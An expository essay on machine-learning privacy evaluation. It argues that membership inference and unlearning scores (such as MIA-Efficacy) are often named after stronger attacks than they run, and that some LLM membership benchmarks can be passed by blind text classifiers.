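# Safety metrics named after stronger tests than the ones they run

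## What a test's name tells the reader

Researchers who test machine-learning systems for safety or privacy usually report the result as a named number, such as an attack success rate, a membership inference score, or a privacy budget. The name stands for a procedure, and many readers know the procedure only by that name. Sometimes the label is a borrowed name, meaning that the computation behind the number is weaker than the test the label normally denotes. The arithmetic can still be correct, and the paper may have described the computation accurately a few pages earlier.

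A membership inference attack (MIA) tries to tell from a trained model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. Two papers could each print a column headed "MIA" and be reporting attacks of very different strength. One might train hundreds of extra models, some with and some without each record, to learn how a model reacts to that record in either case. The other might choose a single cut-off on the model's loss (a measure of how wrong a prediction is, which training reduces) and count every record below it as a member. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares both kinds of attack under the same conditions, using 256 extra models for the stronger one, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, the single cut-off was right 59.4% of the time and LiRA 63.8%.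 The difference was clearer when both attacks were set to wrongly flag only one non-member in a thousand: LiRA still found 8.4% of the members, while the cut-off found 0.0%.

### The parts of a test name

Much of the trouble with "MIA" arises in machine unlearning, the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. The examples to remove form the forget set, and the remaining training data form the retain set. Training a new model from scratch on the retain set is sure to work, and the result is called the retrained baseline. Researchers look for shortcuts because retraining is expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of more than 100 million dollars for training GPT-4. Most shortcuts adjust the existing model and come with no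 guarantee, so researchers have to measure how close the result is to the retrained baseline.

Hayes and colleagues set up that measurement as a game. A challenger trains a model, unlearns the forget set and flips a coin. Depending on the result, the attacker receives either a record from the forget set or one the model never saw, and has to say which it is. The attacker has access to the data distribution and to the training and unlearning algorithms. If unlearned and retrained models had the same distribution, even the best attacker could only guess.

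A reader who sees "MIA" in an unlearning paper will tend to assume the test works like this game, which checks whether the model treats a forgotten record like one it never saw. That requires more than getting the record wrong. It also differs from having weights close to those of a retrained model, which some papers have measured instead. Hayes and colleagues point out that two networks can compute the same function with very different weights.

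A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources. In the game above, the attacker knows both algorithms and may train models to practise on. A test that applies a single cut-off to the loss uses almost none of that knowledge or freedom to train.

Readers also assume that the tested model is the one somebody means to release, produced by the procedure the paper describes, and not a smaller stand-in or the product of an idealised training run. They assume a baseline too, which here is the retrained model. Without it, a low score is hard to interpret. A model that misclassifies the forgotten pictures far more often than a retrained model would has changed, but it is also conspicuous, which an attacker can exploit.

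The last part is how the researchers combine the results. An average-case figure describes performance over many examples or attacks, while a worst-case figure describes performance on the most damaging one. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and right half the time about everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, since A's is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005, but B is useless in practice, while A seriously harms the users it can reliably identify.

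A test's name is borrowed when researchers weaken any of these parts and readers can't tell from the label. Whether this has happened depends partly on when the paper was written. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) reports that early membership inference attacks applied one threshold to all samples, and that calibrating the threshold to each sample improved them greatly. A paper that used a single threshold when that was the usual attack did not borrow the name, but a new paper that uses one without saying so does, because readers now expect the stronger test.

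### Why a failed attack shows less than a successful one

An attack that works within the rules of the threat model proves that a weakness exists. An attack that fails proves only that this particular attack fails. To put it formally, let $A$ be the set of all attackers that the threat model allows, and let $R(a)$ be the harm that attacker $a$ achieves, for instance the share of training members it identifies at a fixed rate of false alarms. The true risk is the harm from the best attacker in the set:

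$$R = \max_{a \in A} R(a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad R(a) \le R \ \text{ for every } a \in A.$$

Any one attack therefore gives a lower bound on the risk. This affects comparisons between models, as in the following example, which uses invented numbers for two models, P and Q, and a threat model that allows three attackers.

| Attacker | Members identified, model P | Members identified, model Q |
|---|---|---|
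| One threshold for all records | 2% | 6% |
| One threshold per class | 9% | 8% |
| A separate rule for each record | 31% | 10% |
| True risk (the maximum) | 31% | 10% |

Researchers who ran only the first attack would report 2% for P and 6% for Q and conclude that P was the more private model. Both figures are correct as lower bounds, but Q is actually the more private model. A weak test doesn't overstate every model's privacy by the same amount, so it can't be trusted even to rank them. If the threat model also allows a fourth attacker that nobody has tried, the 31% is also only a lower bound.

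Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, worked this out for image classifiers, where an attacker alters a picture slightly so that the model mislabels it. They define the true adversarial risk of a model $m$ with parameters $\theta$ as

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(m_\theta(x'), y)\Big].$$

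For each picture $x$ with correct label $y$, the formula takes the highest loss $\ell$ that any permitted alteration $x'$ within a small distance $\epsilon$ gives the model. It then averages these losses over pictures drawn from the data $D$, so $L(\theta)$ is a worst case over alterations but an average over pictures. Because the exact search is generally intractable, papers report a surrogate, $\hat{L}(\theta, f)$, which is the average loss on the alterations that one particular attack $f$ finds. This surrogate can never exceed $L(\theta)$, and Uesato and colleagues call the gap $L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$ the model's obscurity to that attack. An ordinary test-set loss is an unbiased estimate that becomes more precise with more test data, but more test data do not reduce obscurity.

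For metrics on which a high score is good, the bound is reversed. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) notes that a sub-optimal attack gives an upper bound on a classifier's true accuracy under attack. The true accuracy may be close to that bound or far below it, and readers cannot tell which from the original score. Uesato and colleagues examined one defence, a denoiser for ImageNet photographs, that had 75% accuracy under the evaluation its inventors had used but 0% under a stronger attack. For a model trained on attacked images, they could report only that the true accuracy was below the original 47%.

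The asymmetry has limits. An attack that needs the model's weights does not refute a claim limited to outsiders who can only send queries. An attack must also beat chance in the cases that matter. Carlini and colleagues found that the loss cut-off was right about 60% of the time on average, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of pictures it most confidently marked as members. A failed attack is decent evidence of safety if it is the strongest attack anyone knows and has found weaknesses in comparable models. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the evaluation would have detected adversarial inputs if the model had any. Hayes and colleagues similarly conclude that when an attack on unlearning is far from optimal, its failure is little evidence that the unlearning worked. However many attacks fail, a firm upper bound still requires a proof that covers every allowed attacker.

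The amount of computation a strong test requires is a good reason to run a weaker one, but not to give the result the stronger test's name. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) observes that LiRA works well but is computationally demanding because the attacker has to train so many extra models. The CIFAR-10 classifiers that Carlini and colleagues attacked took six minutes each to train, so training 256 of them one after another would take about a day. The same method is infeasible for a model that costs 100 million dollars to train.

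### Older complaints about names

Psychologists call the assumption that identical labels imply identical meaning the "jingle fallacy", which Wikipedia traces to Edward Thorndike's *An Introduction to the Theory of Mental and Social Measurements* (1904). In 1927 Truman Kelley paired it with the "jangle fallacy", the belief that two measures must differ because their names do. *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (Improbable Research, 2020) quotes the psychologist Jack Block, who wrote in a 1995 article that the jingle fallacy "suggests agreements that do not exist". Treating the two "MIA" columns as comparable is a jingle fallacy, and because the weaker test borrows the stronger one's name, the confusion always favours the weaker test.

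*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the starting point for most later work on what entitles a test to its name. It uses "construct" to mean an attribute that a test is supposed to reflect but that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the property it is said to measure. In the paper's example, scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation alone needs no defence, but the claim that X "measures anxiety proneness" does, because X might measure academic ambition instead. The tester then has to look for evidence that separates the two explanations. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, which supports the anxiety reading, and negligible correlations with social class and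 vocational aims, which count against ambition.

If one loss threshold cannot separate these records, the model may have forgotten them, but the threshold may also just be a poor attack. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that in AI evaluation generally, a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what researchers measured. High accuracy on Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable support for a claim about textbook linear algebra, but much weaker support for one about human-level reasoning.

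The best-known complaint about misleading names in AI is McDermott (1976), *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. Programmers liked to label parts of their code with words such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which McDermott called wishful mnemonics. A researcher who does this "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself", McDermott wrote, in a passage that Mitchell (2021) quotes at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. McDermott's advice was to call the main loop G0034 and see whether anybody could still be persuaded that it understood something. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, quotes another version, in which renaming STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 makes a program's supposed knowledge that happiness is a state of mind look much more dubious. The exercise works on metrics too. If the second "MIA" column were renamed "share of pictures on the expected side of one loss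 threshold", it would still be a good measurement, but few people would cite it as evidence of privacy.

Mitchell extends the complaint from programs to benchmarks. When software outscored crowd workers on datasets with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in their titles, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers read better than people. Language models have improved a great deal since, but those scores could not have shown that the claim was true even if it had been, because the datasets tested only narrow versions of the skills and often allowed shortcuts.

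In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) list misuse of language among four bad habits of the field. One form is coining technical terms that have flattering everyday meanings. The form closest to borrowing a test's name is overloading, which means using a precise technical term loosely. They warn that this can hide a lack of progress, because the name of an unsolved task comes to mean something easier. They also report that papers on algorithmic fairness used legal terms such as "disparate impact" as names for simple statistics of a model's predictions. This misled policymakers about how easily engineers could build ethical requirements into software.

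None of these older accounts involves an opponent. A mislabelled personality test may overstate or understate what it measures, but a security test with a weakened attacker can only understate the risk.

### Fraud, declared proxies and spoiled metrics

A metric can get a borrowed name without anyone intending to deceive. The name may come from habit, from a shared code library, or from column headings copied from the previous paper so that the results line up. The critics are careful not to allege dishonesty. Lipton and Steinhardt take several of their bad examples from their own papers, and McDermott ended by saying that most AI workers were responsible people who did good work in a field full of pitfalls. Whether a name is misleading depends on what a competent reader would infer from it, whatever its author had in mind.

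Openly declaring a proxy is different from giving a test a misleading name. Researchers often can't measure what they care about, and a substitute does no harm if everyone knows it is one. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a measurement too narrow to support a broad claim may still support a narrower one. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) tests its defence with four membership inference attacks, ranging from a fixed loss threshold to LiRA, and identifies each separately, so a reader can see which attack produced which number. But a caveat in the methods section is little help to someone who sees only the abstract or a table copied into another paper, so the qualifier has to appear wherever the number does.

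A safety metric named after a stronger test than the one it runs is easily confused with a metric spoiled by optimisation. A spoiled metric may have measured the right thing until developers worked to raise the score, much as teachers can raise exam marks by drilling the exam. A misnamed metric has the wrong name from the start, before anyone has optimised for it. It needs a stronger test or a more modest name, whereas a spoiled metric needs new tests that developers have not trained against. One metric can have both faults. Uesato and colleagues suspected that the original attacks on the image defences they broke were too weak to measure worst-case risk, and that many of the defences scored well by exploiting those attacks' weaknesses.

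## Membership inference scores in image-model unlearning

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* that image classifiers unlearn more successfully if researchers first set most of the weights to zero. They checked the unlearning with several measurements, including a score they call MIA-Efficacy, which at least one 2026 paper still uses. They describe the calculation in full, so readers can compare it with what "membership inference attack" usually means.

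### The MIA-Efficacy calculation

After unlearning, the researchers take equal numbers of pictures from the retain set and from the test set, which the model has never trained on. They train a small classifier, called the predictor, to tell the two groups apart by how confident the model is about each picture. Then they run the predictor on the forget set and count how many pictures it labels as non-members. The score is

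$$\text{MIA-Efficacy} = \frac{TN}{|D_f|},$$

where $TN$ ("true negatives") is the number of forgotten pictures that the predictor labels as non-members and $|D_f|$ is the size of the forget set.

This formula uses only the forgotten pictures. It has no control term for how often the predictor is right about pictures whose status is known, such as the retained ones. A predictor that labelled every picture a non-member would score a perfect 1.0 on any model, including one that had unlearned nothing. Hayes and colleagues instead use balanced accuracy, which averages the attack's success on forgotten pictures and on pictures the model never saw. The same predictor would score 0.5 on that measure, which is chance level.

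Training on equal numbers of members and non-members makes such a lopsided predictor unlikely, but bad unlearning can produce the same score even when the predictor is sensible. If unlearning makes the model far less confident about the forgotten pictures than about pictures it has never seen, the predictor will label all the forgotten pictures non-members. The score will be perfect, even though those pictures are now easy for an attacker to spot. Hayes and colleagues call this over-unlearning.

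The predictor is also trained for a different task from the attacker's in the unlearning game. It learns to tell retained pictures from unseen ones, and its training data includes no forgotten pictures. MIA-Efficacy therefore measures whether forgotten pictures look more like test pictures than like retained ones. This is a reasonable goal for unlearning, but a picture can pass this test and still leave a detectable trace.

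### What the retrained baseline would score

Suppose a forget set holds 1,000 pictures, and the predictor labels 850 of them non-members when researchers run it on the retrained baseline, 840 after unlearning with method A, and 990 after unlearning with method B. The scores are then 0.85, 0.84 and 0.99. Someone who thinks higher is better will choose B, but someone who wants the unlearned model to behave like a retrained one will choose A. They will also be suspicious of B, because the predictor labels at least 140 pictures non-members under B that it labels members under retraining.

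A reader can't tell from the scores which pictures the predictor labels as members. Of the 1,000 pictures, it labels 150 as members under retraining and 160 under method A. These two groups might not overlap at all, in which case the predictor would label 310 pictures differently under the two models, even though the scores are only 0.01 apart.

Jia and colleagues interpret MIA-Efficacy inconsistently. They write that a higher score implies that the model holds less information about the forget set. But they also write that a higher score is not necessarily better and that the aim is to be close to the retrained model, and their main results table gives each method's distance from it. They followed the second rule when they compared three versions of their own unlearning method, which fine-tunes the model on the retain set while penalising large weights. The score was 14.64% with a constant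 penalty and 12.71% with a shrinking penalty, compared with 13.12% for the retrained baseline. The constant penalty gave the highest score, but they preferred the shrinking one, which came closer to the baseline and kept more of the model's accuracy.

The retraining data excluded the forgotten pictures, so "non-member" was the correct label for all of them, but the predictor gave that label to only 13.12%, the baseline score. The forgotten pictures were chosen at random from CIFAR-10, so the retrained model's outputs on them should resemble its outputs on test pictures, and the predictor presumably mislabels most of those too. Even if it labelled every retained picture correctly, its balanced accuracy would be only about 57%.

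The baseline also depends heavily on what the researchers remove. Jia and colleagues ran the same methods on two tasks, forgetting a whole class of pictures and forgetting a random 10% of the training set:

| Model | MIA-Efficacy, whole class removed | MIA-Efficacy, random 10% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained baseline | 100.00% | 13.12% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 75.00% | 14.97% |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 94.03% | 10.04% |

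A model retrained without any pictures of ships, say, never learns to answer "ship", so it gets every ship wrong with minimal confidence in the right label, and the predictor easily classifies the ships as pictures the model wasn't trained on. A model retrained without a random tenth of the pictures has still been trained on thousands of similar ones, and it labels about 95% of the missing pictures correctly.

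Successful unlearning should therefore produce a score near 1 when it removes a whole class, but the same score after removing random pictures would be a sign that something had gone wrong. Lower scores can also mislead. Fine-tuning scored 75% on whole-class removal, but the model still correctly labelled 77% of the pictures in the class it was supposed to have forgotten, while the retrained model labelled none of them correctly.

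### One rule for all pictures or one for each

Hayes and colleagues distinguish population attacks, which apply one decision rule to every picture, from per-example attacks, which fit a separate rule to each. MIA-Efficacy uses a population attack, which is a weakness because pictures differ in how hard they are to learn and to forget. A model may classify a clear photograph of a car with high confidence even if it never trained on it, but a blurred one only if it did, so a rule that suits one picture will fail on the other.

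Their per-example attack, U-LiRA, adapts LiRA to unlearning. Some of the attacker's extra models, known as shadow models, train on a given picture and then unlearn it, while others never train on it. For each shadow model, the attacker records the confidence $p$ in the picture's correct label and rescales it as $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out the values near 0 and 1. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the values from the models that unlearned the picture, with mean $\mu_u$ and variance $\sigma_u^2$, and another to the values from the models that never had it, with mean $\mu_r$ and variance $\sigma_r^2$. If the model under attack produces the value $o$, the likelihood ratio is

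$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\, \mu_u, \sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\, \mu_r, \sigma_r^2)}.$$

The attacker guesses that the model has unlearned the picture if $\Lambda$ is above 1. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the model has unlearned it is $\Lambda/(1+\Lambda)$.

An example with invented numbers shows why this works better than a single threshold. Both curves have a variance of 1, and the model under attack is 92% confident about two different pictures, so $o$ is about 2.5 for each.

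- The first picture is hard. Models that unlearned it average 3 on the rescaled measure, and models that never saw it average 1. The ratio is about 2.7, so the probability that the model unlearned the picture is 73%.
- The second picture is easy. The averages are 5 and 3, the ratio is about 0.05, and the probability is only 5%.

Any single threshold on confidence has to give both pictures the same label.

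Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 image classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set, so each picture was in the training data of 128 models on average. They ran each unlearning method on every model 40 times, using a different forget set each time, which gave 10,240 unlearned models per method. Each forget set contained 200 pictures from a single class, because earlier work had found this the hardest setting for attackers. Half of the unlearned models served as shadow models and half as targets. For each target, the attacks had to distinguish the 200 forgotten pictures from 200 unseen ones of the same class.

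Before any unlearning, a population attack and U-LiRA both reached more than 85% accuracy. The two best unlearning methods reduced the population attack's accuracy to below 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. U-LiRA still scored above 70% on them, and its advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. The two methods were SCRUB, which trains the model to move away from its old predictions on the forget set and keep them on the retain set, and the weight-penalty method of Jia and colleagues, usually called $\ell_1$-sparse. On MIA-Efficacy, $\ell_1$-sparse had come within half a percentage point of the retrained baseline, although on a different forgetting task.

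The population attack in this comparison was one from Kurmanji and colleagues, not MIA-Efficacy. It trains a simple classifier on the attacked model's own outputs for half of the forgotten pictures and half of the unseen ones, then tests it on the remaining halves. This favours the attacker, who gets labelled examples of forgotten pictures. Hayes and colleagues also tried the other population attacks in the unlearning literature, including the type that Jia and colleagues use, and none did better. Their results therefore probably overstate how well population attacks work as a group.

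U-LiRA gives a probability for each picture, so it can also show whose privacy improves and whose worsens after unlearning. Every method that Hayes and colleagues tested made some of the forgotten pictures easier to identify than before. SCRUB and $\ell_1$-sparse also increased the leakage for more than half of the retained pictures. The result for a given picture also depends on chance. For one picture, Hayes and colleagues produced 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order of their training data. U-LiRA was usually right about these models, but it wrongly classified ten of them as never having been trained on the picture. A single unlearned model is therefore a poor basis for telling somebody that their picture is safe.

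A common objection to U-LiRA is that its attacker is unrealistically strong, since few outsiders know the training procedure and can sample from the same data. Hayes and colleagues accept that this may not be realistic in most settings, but they reply that unlearning papers rarely specify which attacker they want to stop, and that privacy is generally a worst-case property. A weaker test could be appropriate for a paper that specifies a weaker attacker in its threat model.

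U-LiRA is not the strongest possible attack either. It assumes that the rescaled confidences follow a bell curve, but unlearning can distort their distribution. Hayes and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 image for which U-LiRA was right only 50.1% of the time, while the same method with a more flexible curve was right 55.6% of the time.

### The records most at risk

U-LiRA fits a separate rule to each picture, but Hayes and colleagues still chose the pictures at random and averaged the results. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues argue in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) that this understates the leakage, because models memorise most pictures only slightly and a few very strongly. To find the strongly memorised ones, their framework, RULI, first runs LiRA on ordinary trained models and selects 600 "vulnerable" pictures that are easy to identify and 600 "protected"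 ones that are hard to identify. The unlearning method has to forget both kinds together, but RULI scores the attack only on the vulnerable ones.

U-LiRA compares how an unlearned model responds to a forgotten picture with how retrained models respond to it. But unlearning also changes how a model responds to pictures it never saw, so RULI replaces the retrained models with unlearned models that never trained on the forgotten picture. It also replaces U-LiRA's bell curves with more flexible ones.

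Naderloui and colleagues report the true-positive rate at 1% false positives: the share of forgotten pictures that the attack finds when it may wrongly accuse only one unseen picture in a hundred. Guessing would find 1%. To separate the effect of the new attack from the effect of the new targets, they tried all four combinations on CIFAR-10, averaging over ten runs:

| Attack | Target pictures | SCRUB | $\ell_1$-sparse |
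|---|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | Random, from one class | 1.13% | 0.5% |
| RULI | Random, from one class | 1.7% | 1.37% |
| U-LiRA | Vulnerable | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| RULI | Vulnerable | 11.8% | 1.4% |

For SCRUB, most of the increase comes from the choice of pictures. Running U-LiRA on vulnerable pictures instead of random ones raises its rate from 1.13% to 8.6%, and switching to RULI adds another 3.2 percentage points. For $\ell_1$-sparse, every figure is close to what guessing would give, and U-LiRA does slightly better than RULI on the vulnerable pictures. The table therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that random targets hide leakage than to the claim that U-LiRA is a poor attack.

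Other methods did worse in a separate experiment with one run per method. RULI found 22.75% of the vulnerable pictures after gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning, and 8.53% after SCRUB. Yet the gap between the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set and a retrained model's was almost the same for both methods, at 7.75 and 7.5 percentage points respectively. The accuracy gap is evidently a poor guide to how many individual pictures an attacker can find.

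The U-LiRA figures need some caution because Naderloui and colleagues wrote their own version of the attack from the published description. On random pictures from one class, their attack on SCRUB was 53.75% accurate, while Hayes and colleagues reported more than 70%. The models that Hayes and colleagues attacked reached only 73% accuracy on test pictures, partly because they were trained on less data and without the usual random alterations, while those in the Naderloui study reached at least 88%. Models that generalise poorly tend to leak more about their training data, which may explain much of the gap. Naderloui and colleagues also used fewer shadow models and larger forget sets. Comparisons within each paper are therefore safer than comparisons between them.

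RULI also includes a separate test of how closely an unlearned model imitates a retrained one. On this test, $\ell_1$-sparse did worse than SCRUB, even though it leaked less. With vulnerable targets, the attack could tell $\ell_1$-sparse results from retrained ones 81.1% of the time, against 67.4% for SCRUB.

Forgotten pictures are hard to find in an $\ell_1$-sparse model, apparently because the method damages the model's memory of many other difficult pictures just as badly. In another experiment, the $\ell_1$-sparse model correctly labelled only 45% of the vulnerable pictures in its retain set, against 96% for a retrained model. A single column headed "MIA" therefore cannot report both closeness to retraining and protection from an attacker, which are different properties.

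Naderloui and colleagues left whole-class removal out of their privacy tests. An attacker who knows that every picture of a ship was unlearned can tell from a picture's subject whether it was among them, without querying the model. Some membership inference datasets for language models have a similar flaw.

### Recent uses of the weak scores

These criticisms have not ended the practice. In *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) study how to make a model forget some pictures without harming its performance on closely related ones. In their main experiment, a classifier that sorts CIFAR-100 pictures into 20 broad categories has to forget aquarium fish while still recognising the four other kinds of fish. They assess privacy using Jia and colleagues' calculation, state that a higher score means more successful removal, and conclude from a score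 of 0.99 that their method effectively removes the information about the forget set.

Whether 0.99 is a good result depends on what a retrained model would score, and Cheng and colleagues do not mention that baseline when they discuss the number. The task falls between removing a whole class and removing random pictures. A model retrained without aquarium fish would still have learned the category "fish" from the other four kinds, and would probably recognise a fair number of aquarium fish as fish. The unlearned model labels about 2% of unseen aquarium fish correctly, compared with about 78% of the other unseen fish. A gap this large would be unusual in a model that had never seen an aquarium fish, and an attacker could learn from it what the model had been made to forget. Retraining was also practical, since Cheng and colleagues put it at 70 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 14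 minutes for their method.

Cheng and colleagues say openly that they want to reduce the model's performance on the forget set as far as possible, and they distinguish this from the privacy-focused aim of imitating a retrained model. Their aim is sensible if the data are toxic or mislabelled. A score of 0.99 may well show that they achieved it, but it does not show that the forgotten pictures are private.

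*Graph Federated Unlearning for Privacy Preservation* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different calculation with a similar fault. Several clients hold graph data, such as networks of papers that cite each other, and train a shared model without pooling their records. When a client leaves, the model has to forget that client's data. The "MIA rate" is the share of the departed client's records on which the model's loss is below a fixed threshold, and Ma and colleagues treat a lower rate as better. This reverses the scale of MIA-Efficacy, so an attack that labelled every record a non-member would give a perfect rate of 0%.

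On one of their four datasets, the retrained baseline has a rate of 2.89% and their own method has a rate of 0.18%. They count this as a success, though it could equally be a sign of over-unlearning. They also choose the threshold before unlearning begins, then train the model to push its loss on the departed client's data above that threshold by a set margin, so the rate partly measures whether the training reached its own target. This attack is static, whereas a real attacker could choose another threshold.

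These two papers show that researchers were still publishing such scores two years after Hayes and colleagues' critique, but two papers are too few to show how common the scores are.

### Whether a cheap attack ranks methods correctly

Hayes and colleagues themselves provide the best argument for attacks that need little compute. They ranked the unlearning methods from most to least vulnerable using the population attack and U-LiRA, and the two rankings were similar. They conclude that an attack needing less compute may be enough to tell which of two methods is better. This is useful because few teams can produce thousands of unlearned models every time they adjust a setting. RULI needs less compute than U-LiRA, but still a lot. For 1,200 target pictures, Naderloui and colleagues estimate that RULI takes about 36 times as much compute as training one shadow model, and U-LiRA about 270 times.

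Even a correct ranking of unlearning methods doesn't show that the best ones protect privacy. SCRUB and $\ell_1$-sparse were the best methods under both attacks, yet U-LiRA was still right about more than 70% of the pictures. A ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between methods, but a person who has asked for a photograph to be removed needs to know whether an attacker can still find it.

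The ranking argument also doesn't carry over to MIA-Efficacy when readers treat higher as better. Hayes and colleagues ranked methods by how often an attacker correctly told forgotten pictures from unseen ones. Over-unlearning makes the two easier to tell apart, which lowers a method's place in their ranking but raises its MIA-Efficacy.

Nor do cheap attacks always get the order right. Naderloui and colleagues tested SCRUB and $\ell_1$-sparse on a larger model, a vision transformer trained on the TinyImageNet pictures, with a forget set made up only of vulnerable pictures. They ran RULI alongside a population attack aimed at the same 500 targets:

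| Measure | $\ell_1$-sparse | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|
| Population attack, accuracy | 55.1% | 52.4% |
| RULI, accuracy | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| Population attack, true positives at 1% false positives | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| RULI, true positives at 1% false positives | 2.4% | 11.7% |

SCRUB looks slightly safer than $\ell_1$-sparse under the population attack, but RULI finds almost five times as many of SCRUB's forgotten pictures. With so few targets, SCRUB's small lead under the population attack could easily be chance, but in that case the attack missed a large difference between the two methods. When Naderloui and colleagues mixed the vulnerable pictures with others in the forget set, $\ell_1$-sparse did better under both attacks, although the gap between the methods was only 1.5 percentage points in the population attack's accuracy and 6.6 in RULI's.

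## Membership inference benchmarks that can be passed without the model

The usual mistake in testing membership inference on large language models has been to overstate the attack's strength, whereas a weak attack on an unlearned image classifier makes the classifier look more private than it is. Researchers have reported high scores for attacks on benchmarks where a simple program can score even higher by reading the texts without access to the model.

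### How researchers build the benchmarks

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gave membership inference its usual meaning. Its attacker looked for differences between a model's predictions on its training records and on other records. The name therefore implies that the evidence comes from the model. Researchers who train the target model can guarantee this by training it on a random part of a dataset and holding back the rest. Apart from chance, the members and non-members then differ only in whether the model trained on them, so an attacker who ignores the model can only guess.

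Members and non-members can rarely be drawn at random from the same data for a large language model, because most developers don't publish their training data or set aside a random part of it. Researchers instead take members from sources that the developer probably used, and non-members from elsewhere, often from texts written after the developer stopped collecting data. The labels are mostly right, but the two groups differ in age as well as in membership.

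Suppose a developer stopped collecting data at the end of 2020, and a benchmark contains 100 news articles from 2015 to 2020 as members and 100 from 2023 as non-members. A simple rule labels an article a non-member if it mentions any year after 2020, and a member otherwise. If 90 of the newer articles mention such a year and none of the older ones do, the rule labels 190 of the 200 articles correctly, or 95%. It would get the same score against the benchmark's labels even if the model had trained on none of the articles.

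A real attack queries the model, but the same difference can raise its score. Most attacks on language models measure how well the model predicts a text. A model trained on text up to 2020 tends to predict an article from 2018 better than one about the events of 2023, even if it was trained on neither. An attack may therefore be detecting the age of the articles, and we can't tell from its score whether it detects anything else.

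A membership inference benchmark can be passed without the model when its members and non-members are drawn from different distributions, a problem researchers call distribution shift. The usual check is a blind baseline, a classifier that uses only the texts. If it does better than chance, the two groups differ in some way that has nothing to do with the model.

### Eight benchmarks and three simple classifiers

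Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, ran this check on eight published datasets. They used three methods:

- **Dates.** A program extracts the dates in a text and labels it a member if they all fall before a cut-off.
- **Word counts.** A "bag-of-words" classifier, which ignores word order, learns from 80% of the labelled texts which words are typical of members. Das and colleagues then test it on the other 20%.
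- **Rare phrases.** A program searches part of the data for words and short phrases that are much more common in members than in non-members, then labels any new text containing one of them a member.

On all eight datasets, at least one of these methods beat the best published attack. Three of the results show how much the margin varied:

| Dataset | False positives allowed | Members found, best published attack | Members found, blind classifier |
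|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. Checking dates was enough to find 52.3% of the members, and counting words found nearly all of them.

The Gutenberg dataset was designed to avoid this problem by including only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But the non-members were books that Project Gutenberg added to its website later, after it had changed the format of its prefaces. For instance, links that used to end in ".htm" now ended in ".html". When Das and colleagues used only the text of the books, they found 16.6% of the members, slightly below the best published attack but far above the 1% expected from guessing.

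The arXiv dataset compares scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March. Even one month apart, the two sets differed in wording. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a label used for submissions to a computer-vision conference.

Das and colleagues say the published attacks perform "worse than chance" on these datasets, which is a little harsh. Their word-count classifier learned from labelled members and non-members, whereas many of the published attacks, including the best one on WikiMIA, use no labels. On three of the eight datasets, the blind classifier won by less than one percentage point. The comparison is still a valid test of the benchmarks, because no blind classifier would beat chance on a sound benchmark, however much labelled data it had. An attack that scores lower than a blind classifier may be detecting some real membership, but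 these datasets can't show it.

### The check on newer benchmarks

Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, repeated the exercise on more recent text benchmarks and extended it to pictures. They computed standard texture and shape statistics for the pictures and gave them to a simple classifier. They report most results as an AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

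On WikiMIA-24, an updated version of WikiMIA, the blind classifier had an AUC of 0.999, against 0.998 for the best published attack. On VL-MIA-DALL-E, a set of pictures, the figures were 0.999 and 0.84. The published attacks did better than the blind classifier on the other three text tests, but this doesn't show that those benchmarks are sound. The blind classifier still scored 0.85 and 0.96 on two of them. On the third, WikiMIA-hard, it scored 0.58, which suggests a much smaller shift between members and non-members.

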